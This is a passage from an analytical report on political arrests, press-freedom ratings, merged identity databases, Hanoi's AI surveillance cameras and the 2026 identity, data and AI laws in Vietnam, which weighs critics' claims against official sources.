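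Amnesty's annual review and Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Vietnam* (2026) give lower totals for the same year. The lowest comes from Defend the Defenders (2026), a Vietnamese activist group that refers to the country's "communist regime".

| Group | Arrests in 2025 | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The 88 Project | 56 | Named people in political cases it can track |
| Amnesty International | At least 43 | People prosecuted for expression under four Penal Code articles |
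| Human Rights Watch | At least 40 | People arrested for criticising the government |
| Defend the Defenders | 34 | Activists |

The totals differ, as one would expect from their different definitions, and adding them together would count many people more than once.

The choice of 2022 as a starting point matters more. Human Rights Watch counted at least 41 arrests of activists and bloggers in 2017, before the Assembly had passed the cybersecurity law, and at least 40 arrests for criticizing the government in 2025. The two categories may not match exactly, but the counts do not suggest a steady rise since the law. Swanton calls today's Vietnam a "literal police state" and contrasts it with a relatively open period in the 2010s, but the arrest totals alone do not support that contrast. His group's evidence about who gets arrested is more persuasive, since it now includes exiles and people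 who help villagers file legal complaints.

Prison sentences under Article 331 of the Penal Code show a clearer increase. The article punishes "abusing" democratic freedoms to harm the interests of the state, organisations or individuals, with up to seven years in prison. Human Rights Watch found at least 124 people sentenced under it between 2018 and February 2025, compared with 28 reported under its predecessor, Article 258, from 2011 to 2017. The average rose from four people a year to about 17, counting the earlier period as seven years, including both end years, rather than the six the group gives.

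The researchers used court documents, state and independent media and hundreds of social media posts, so both totals are minimums that include only the cases found in those sources. Wider use of social media may have made recent cases easier to find, but that probably does not explain a fourfold rise. In 2025 alone, Human Rights Watch counted at least 32 people jailed under the article, some of whom are also among the 124.

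Not all of the people jailed were dissidents. Trần Đình Triển, a lawyer and senior party member, was sentenced to three years in prison after writing three Facebook posts critical of the chief justice. Trương Huy San, a journalist with more than 350,000 followers, had written about the danger of concentrating power in the Ministry of Public Security before his arrest in June 2024. He was sentenced to two and a half years.

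### What the international ratings can show

Reporters Without Borders ranked Vietnam 174th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026, one place lower than the year before. Vietnam's score rose by 1.5 points, to 21.15, according to *Việt Nam Ranks Last in Southeast Asia* (2026) in the independent magazine The Vietnamese. A country can improve its score and still fall in the ranking if others improve more.

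The number of journalists in prison has also fallen. Reporters Without Borders counted 38 in August 2025 and 29 in a later statement on the case of the journalist Lê Anh Hùng. The group does not explain the decline, which could just mean that some had finished their sentences.

VietnamPlus complains that the ranking relies on one-sided surveys and treats privately owned media as the only legitimate model. It cites as counter-evidence the 778 press organisations and nearly 21,000 accredited journalists working in Vietnam at the end of 2025. Surveys of specialists do involve judgement, so a difference of one or two places means little. But the number of newspapers is a poor measure of their freedom when the state permits no independent ones, and VietnamPlus itself calls the existing ones part of a "revolutionary press system".

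Freedom House's *Vietnam* gives the country 20 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties and 22 for internet freedom. Vietnam's deputy foreign ministry spokesman, Ngô Toàn Thắng, dismissed an earlier internet freedom rating as subjective and wrong, according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam refutes low Internet freedom ranking by Freedom House*.

The internet score is better evidence of continuity than of either law's effects. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* (2020) also gave Vietnam 22, down from 24 the year before. The latest internet report on Vietnam is from 2025, before the new law took effect. Even the 2026 edition, which covers only 38 countries, stops at the end of May, a month before the law took effect.

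### How much is due to the cybersecurity law?

Courts impose the prison sentences mainly under the Penal Code. Article 117, on propaganda against the state, carries up to 20 years, and Article 331 has predecessors dating back to 1985. Courts could still use both articles if the National Assembly repealed the Cybersecurity Law. The critics recognise this, and Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the United Nations Human Rights Committee during its periodic review* (2025) asks Vietnam to repeal the two articles as well as the Cybersecurity Law.

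The effects of Article 331 and the cybersecurity law cannot be separated by timing, because the article came into force in January 2018 and the law a year later. Article 331 also widened the grounds for the heavier sentence of two to seven years, from "serious circumstances" under its predecessor, Article 258, to a "negative impact" on social security, order and safety. The new article, the cybersecurity law and a political decision to pursue more people could each have contributed to the rise in convictions.

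Some cases barely involve the internet. Đào Bá Cường, an ironworker whose son had died in police custody, was sentenced to two years in prison under Article 331. The accusations included livestreaming, but also sending petitions and walking through town in funeral clothes with his son's portrait. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports five arrests since late June over the publication of a book about Hồ Chí Minh.

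The cybersecurity law itself makes it easier to identify people, remove their posts and punish minor offenders, but other rules also contribute to this. Decree 147, a November 2024 internet regulation, had already required platforms to verify users by phone number or official document and to search for illegal content. Amnesty traces many of the fines in 2025 to Decree 14/2022, with typical amounts of 5 to 10 million đồng. The popcorn fine falls within that range, and the ministry imposed it before the 2025 law took effect, so that law cannot have caused it.

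The number of criminal offences may soon grow as well. In August 2026, Deputy Minister of Public Security Lê Văn Tuyến presented a proposed revision of the Penal Code. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese government proposes scrapping death penalty for 6 offenses* (2026) reports that the revision would add nine crimes and cut the number of capital offences from ten to four. Human Rights Watch had already urged the authorities to reject proposed changes that violate basic rights.

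## What do critics say this means for AI surveillance and state-led AI?

Critics of AI surveillance in Vietnam focus mostly on what the police could do with it, rather than on anything the police are known to have done. They argue that the police can already find out who is behind an account and have posts removed, and that AI and merged databases would let them use those powers on many more people with little extra effort. The AI Law might have set limits, but Article 1.2 excludes AI used solely for national defence, security and cryptography.

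Few critics make all of these points together. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and Reporters Without Borders mainly criticize existing police powers, and *World Report 2026; Vietnam* adds that a political restructuring in 2025 further strengthened the Ministry of Public Security. *Vietnam's most important party congress in years entrenches repression*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, accuses Tô Lâm of using "Chinese-style surveillance" to destroy opposition. That accusation is about surveillance and internet control in general.

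The point about AI and databases comes mostly from Vietnamese writers who publish abroad. The 88 Project also raises it in *New restrictions on freedom of expression in Vietnam* (2025), which has a section on AI surveillance of social media. The point about Article 1.2 rests more on the text of the law than on these critics' writing. The link to Resolution 57 is also largely an inference, since the two most detailed critical articles, discussed below, do not mention the resolution.

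### What Resolution 57 asks for

The Political Bureau's *Resolution 57-NQ/TW 2024 on breakthroughs in the development of science, technology, innovation* (2024) is mainly a plan for economic growth. Its targets for 2030 are for Vietnam to rank among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development and for the digital economy to make up at least 30 percent of GDP. It also calls for at least 3 percent of the state budget to go to science, innovation and digital transformation. Under the resolution, lawmakers must give up the attitude that "if it cannot be managed, it should be prohibited", which parts of the Cybersecurity Law reflect.

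It also calls for turning data into "a key means of production", a Marxist term for the things an economy needs in order to produce. Tô Lâm had already called users' data the property and resource of Vietnam in 2018.

The resolution refers to security throughout and describes cybersecurity and national sovereignty in cyberspace as an "inseparable" requirement of digital development. It calls for connected national databases, Vietnamese social networks and "intelligent monitoring and operation systems to strengthen public management". The last phrase could mean a traffic control room or something much more intrusive. The resolution does not mention facial recognition or contain instructions for police to watch critics.

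Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Responsive Centralism*, argue that the party embraced digital reform largely because its authority now depends on delivering results. They distinguish "developmental" reform, which puts growth and public services first, from "securitarian" reform, which is built around security and surveillance. They point out that Vietnam rose from 86th to 71st in the UN's e-government index between 2020 and 2024, and that the digital economy reached 18.3 percent of GDP. Both work at a state academy, which might make them less inclined to dwell on repression. But their account assumes only that the party wants growth, not that it is benevolent, and it explains most of Resolution 57 better than a plan for surveillance would. The same systems can also serve both aims, since a database that speeds up pension claims can help the police find claimants.

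### Who carries it out

Resolution 57 put the general secretary in charge of a central steering committee. VietNamNet reported its creation in January 2025, with 19 members and Tô Lâm as chairman. He was still chairman after a 2026 reshuffle, according to Tran's *Vietnam reshuffles central steering committee on science and technology*.

On 30 July 2026, Tô Lâm signed a Politburo decision that replaced him with the prime minister, Lê Minh Hưng, as head of the 31-member Central Steering Committee on Development of Science, Technology, Innovation. The minister of public security, Lương Tam Quang, became standing deputy head, a post that normally involves handling day-to-day work. The head of the party's personnel commission had held that post after the earlier reshuffle. According to the Ministry of Public Security's *Personnel of Central Steering Committee on Development of Science, Technology,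 Innovation* (2026), one of Quang's deputies is also a member, so his ministry is the only one with two seats. The science minister is a standing member.

The Ministry of Public Security is also the standing agency of the government's own committee for carrying out the resolution, according to the ministry's *Efforts to accelerate scientific and technological development, innovation, digital transformation* (2026). A separate party directive, reported in VietNamNet's *Vietnam to enforce mandatory ID verification for all social media users*, gives the ministry the lead on cybersecurity and data protection across the whole political system, from the design of systems to their operation.

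Tô Lâm's formal role in the programme has shrunk while his former ministry's has grown, though as general secretary he still outranks everyone on the committee. These appointments are good evidence that the police have a leading role in Vietnam's digital policy, but they do not show how the police will use that role.

### Merged databases and citizen scores

*Việt Nam's Push for Information Control* (The Vietnamese Magazine, 2025), by Thiên Lương and Tịch Dạ, gives the most detailed account of the database problem. The article, first published in the Vietnamese-language magazine Luật Khoa, describes how the government is connecting records on land, tax, health, education and much else, often through VNeID, the ministry's electronic identity app. Personal identification numbers have replaced tax numbers. Social insurance records for more than 93 million people are moving into the app, and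 the government planned to require it for check-in on domestic flights from December 2025. In August 2025 the ministry opened a national data centre to hold information from across the state.

Each of these records has an ordinary use, but critics worry about combining them, because an officer who can search all of them might learn where a blogger works, how much she earns, when she last flew and which clinic she visits. They argue that no independent body supervises the ministry's access, and that people have to bring complaints about the ministry to the ministry itself.

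Some of their claims are about what could happen. They write, for instance, that the app can track what people read because it carries articles from the party newspaper, but they give no evidence that the ministry does this. Their table of foreign data regulators is also unreliable, since it lists the Council on Foreign Relations as the American governing body.

The critics also acknowledge facts that weaken the comparison with China. They consider Vietnam's efforts modest in scale, and the systems often fail. VNeID repeatedly malfunctioned when people tried to link bank accounts to collect a National Day gift of 100,000 đồng (about $4). An unreliable system may be poor at surveillance but can still do harm. According to VietNamNet's *Vietnam may ban social platforms from asking for ID photos* (2025), the authorities investigated 16 cases of leaked or sold official data in 2023, and some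 of the sellers offered live look-ups of personal information.

The ministry's December 2025 proposal to score and rank citizens through VNeID was a more direct threat. The Vietnamese Magazine's *Ministry of Public Security Pushes Social Credit System Without Waiting for Lawmakers* (2025) reports that the ministry marked the draft government resolution urgent. Critics feared discrimination and "latent" punishment, according to The Vietnamese Magazine's *Is Citizen Ranking the Real Goal of Việt Nam's Resolution* (2026). Someone with a low score might, for example, be denied a service without a court finding that they had done wrong.

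Nguyễn Ngọc Như Quỳnh, a blogger and former political prisoner known as Mother Mushroom, attacked the citizen-scoring proposal in Asia Times. She reported that it would class people as "positive", "basic" or "unranked", and she is one of the few critics to explicitly link citizen scoring to the ministry's plans for AI and big data. She also calls it a "near-certainty" that the system would depend on Chinese equipment, but she names no supplier and cites no contract or other evidence. The plan would be worrying even without Chinese equipment. However, it was still a draft, and in September 2025 Thiên Lương and Tịch Dạ had found that scoring in Vietnam was mainly about financial credit.

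### What Hanoi's cameras do

AI cameras are the most visible part of the system. VGP's *Ha Noi to install 261 AI surveillance cameras by December 18* (2025), from the government's news portal, lists facial recognition, number plate detection and crowd monitoring among the functions of Hanoi's first 261 cameras. The city's police chief said they could automatically recognise wanted people and alert a command centre, according to VietnamPlus' *AI-powered cameras poised to replace police on streets by Dec.18*.

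The network then grew quickly. *Hanoi police to deploy 2,460 AI cameras to boost security* (Minh Duy and Hong Quang, 2026) gives the figures for the next two stages, and *Hanoi to install more than 24,000 AI cameras in 2026* (DTiNews, 2026) describes the largest stage.

| Stage | AI cameras | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first cameras | 261 | Traffic, number plates, crowds, wanted people |
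| December 2025 | 1,837 | Traffic command, public safety, investigations |
| July 2026 | 2,460 | 2,209 for traffic, 251 for public order |
| Planned for late 2026 | 21,671 | Public security, congestion, pollution, flooding |

The police put the total number of cameras after July 2026 at nearly 5,000. About nine in ten of the 2,460 July cameras are for traffic, which supports the official description of the project. The 21,671 planned cameras would change that balance, because public security is among their main purposes. The often quoted figure of more than 24,000 combines the July and planned cameras, so it is a target for 2026 rather than the size of the existing network.

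Most documented results are mundane. In one week, AI cameras recorded hundreds of offences such as littering and blocking the pavement, according to Lao Động's *AI cameras are increasingly effective*. Hanoi police say the cameras also help them track suspects. In June 2026, police in Phú Thọ province used facial recognition to identify 18 teenagers who were preparing for a violent public disturbance, and intervened within 30 minutes, according to OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Prevent Youth Gang Violence in Phú Thọ* (2026). This source is an entry in a database of AI incidents and its summary is AI-generated, so the details need some caution. If the account is accurate, the cameras may have prevented injuries, but it also means that police can identify a group of young people in a public place within half an hour.

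None of these accounts describes the police using an AI camera to find a dissident, which is a real gap in the critics' case. The gap is not very reassuring, though, because the police have every reason to publicise the arrest of a gang and little reason to explain how they traced a blogger. Facial recognition that searches for "wanted" people will find whoever is on the list, which could include people wanted for anti-state propaganda under Article 117 as well as burglars.

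Private cameras may add far more footage. In March 2026 the government approved a plan to connect them to police monitoring centres. *Vietnam OKs plan to share private camera data with local police* (Minh Duy and Hong Quang, 2026) gives the timetable. A pilot ran from April to September in Hanoi, Gia Lai and An Giang. Camera systems in all 34 provinces and cities are due to be connected by the end of 2027, and household and business cameras will follow from January 2028.

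Owners are supposed to share footage by agreement, though the people filmed have no part in that agreement. But the authorities may request data without the owner's consent in emergencies, disasters, anti-terrorism operations and cases of threats to national security. The last exception is troubling because Vietnamese officials interpret national security broadly. If the police wanted footage of a protest outside a shop, they might get it even if the shopkeeper refused.

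The ministry (Bộ Công an) has also drafted a national standard for public security cameras, *Hệ thống camera giám sát bảo đảm an ninh, trật tự* (2026), which lists behaviours that the camera software should recognise. Some of the unease comes from inside the country's security industry. In Hanoi Times' *Hanoi's surveillance revolution as 40,000 cameras reshape urban security*, Vũ Ngọc Sơn of the National Cyber Security Association warns that without proper rules, people could misuse or leak personal images from the cameras.

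### The identity and data laws of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the National Assembly passed a Law on Electronic Identification and Authentication and a Data Security Law. *Kỳ họp thứ 2, Quốc hội khóa XVI* (2026), a report in the state news agency magazine Báo ảnh Việt Nam, records 473 of 478 votes for the identification law, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

Under that law, the state will automatically create electronic identities for people whose official records are complete. Account holders will have to use them to verify themselves in fields the law treats as high-risk, including banking, telecoms, online shopping and social media. The government will set the timetable. Since Decree 333 already requires verified accounts, the new law mainly strengthens the link between an account and a real person. Depending on how the government builds the system, the police might no longer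 need to ask a platform who owns an account.

The ministry's stated reasons were online fraud and the abuse of identities through deepfakes, according to Viet Nam News' *Public security ministry proposes new law to tackle online fraud* (2026). Viet Nam News' *Electronic identification must go hand in hand with privacy protection* reports that a minister promised in November that electronic identification would go "hand in hand" with privacy protection. The law partly supports this promise. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Luật Định danh và xác thực điện tử* (2026), a summary in the government's online newspaper, lists rules against collecting data for the wrong purpose or collecting it twice. People must also consent before anyone uses information that contains their personal data. But the 2025 Cybersecurity Law already lets the police obtain user data without consent, and nothing in the official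 summaries suggests that the new law limits that power.

Critics' most alarming claim about the law concerns an earlier draft. In July, Hoàng (2026) reported in *Việt Nam's Draft Electronic ID Law Could Track Every Facebook 'Like'* that the ministry wanted to identify "events, transactions, and behaviors" on digital platforms. By October, the aim was to "identify everything", according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Nhằm xử lý triệt để tài khoản ảo, lừa đảo trực tuyến* (2026), but the examples were vehicles, places, goods, property, connected devices and digital assets. Official summaries of the final law do not mention behaviour, so it would be wrong to cite Hoàng's headline as a description of what the Assembly passed.

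The Data Security Law also changed during drafting. In July, a note by Bộ Công an (2026) described a national centre under the ministry that would monitor important data infrastructure in real time. That version had four levels of data risk, while the one sent to the Assembly on 4 November had five, according to Viet Nam News' *NA to scrutinise laws on data security, e-identification and authentication* (2026). The November version also provided for human oversight of automated decisions and banned data poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting the data used to train AI. The proposed centre would give the ministry more control over important systems, but monitoring a database for intruders is different from reading its contents.

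Vietnam also has a Personal Data Protection Law, passed in 2025, so The Vietnamese Magazine overstated the problem when it wrote in January 2026 that the country still lacked a comprehensive framework for protecting personal data. Its complaint about the absence of limits on state power is more serious. The personal data bill that deputies considered in May 2025 included a ban on social networks asking users for photos of their identity documents, which restrains companies but does not limit police access.

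### What the AI Law covers

The AI Law is the government's best answer to the critics, at least on paper. It has applied since 1 March 2026, and VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the official English translation. Article 4 requires humans to be able to oversee and intervene in the decisions of AI systems. Article 11 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and requires labels on deepfakes. The law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep technical records and have the system assessed before use.

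Vietnam's AI Law contains no general ban on facial recognition without consent, although JURIST's *Vietnam implements sweeping AI law* reports one under a top tier of "unacceptable" risk. Article 9 has only three risk levels and no such tier, and the prohibited acts in Article 7 do not mention faces or biometric data. A particular use of facial recognition could still be illegal, because Article 7.3 forbids operating AI with data in ways that break other laws, including those on personal data. JURIST may have carried over the "unacceptable" category from the EU's AI Act, which Vietnam's law resembles in other ways. Lawyers allied with Baker McKenzie read the text similarly, noting that Vietnam's list of prohibited acts lacks detailed EU categories such as the untargeted scraping of facial images, and that its broad wording gives the authorities extensive enforcement powers.

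Article 1.2 excludes only AI "dedicated solely" to defence, security and cryptography. The law therefore does not cover a system that intelligence officers use only to hunt for spies. Hanoi's cameras also measure traffic and catch speeding drivers, so on a plain reading the law should cover them. Article 7 lists national security and public order separately, which suggests that ordinary policing is not "security" under Article 1.2. However, the law does not specify who decides whether a system qualifies for the exclusion. The ministry could run its face-matching software as a separate system and declare that system a security tool.

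If the law covers the cameras and they count as high-risk, the police must write an impact assessment that identifies the risks and explains how humans can intervene. Article 27 requires them to publish it, except for state secrets and certain other information. An officer would also remain responsible for any decision based on a match.

The Ministry of Science and Technology leads on AI under Article 30. Its minister presented the bill to the Assembly, which approved it by 429 votes out of 434, according to VnExpress' *National Assembly passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By contrast, the police both drafted and enforce the Cybersecurity Law. But Article 6.4 of the AI law lets each ministry write detailed AI rules for its own field, which presumably includes policing. Article 17 also places the national AI database at the National Data Center, which belongs to the Ministry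 of Public Security. The science ministry would need to be willing to challenge this much more powerful ministry.

Systems already in use when the law took effect generally have until 1 March 2027 to comply. Those systems would include the 1,837 cameras from December 2025, but not the 2,460 that Hanoi's police switched on in July 2026.
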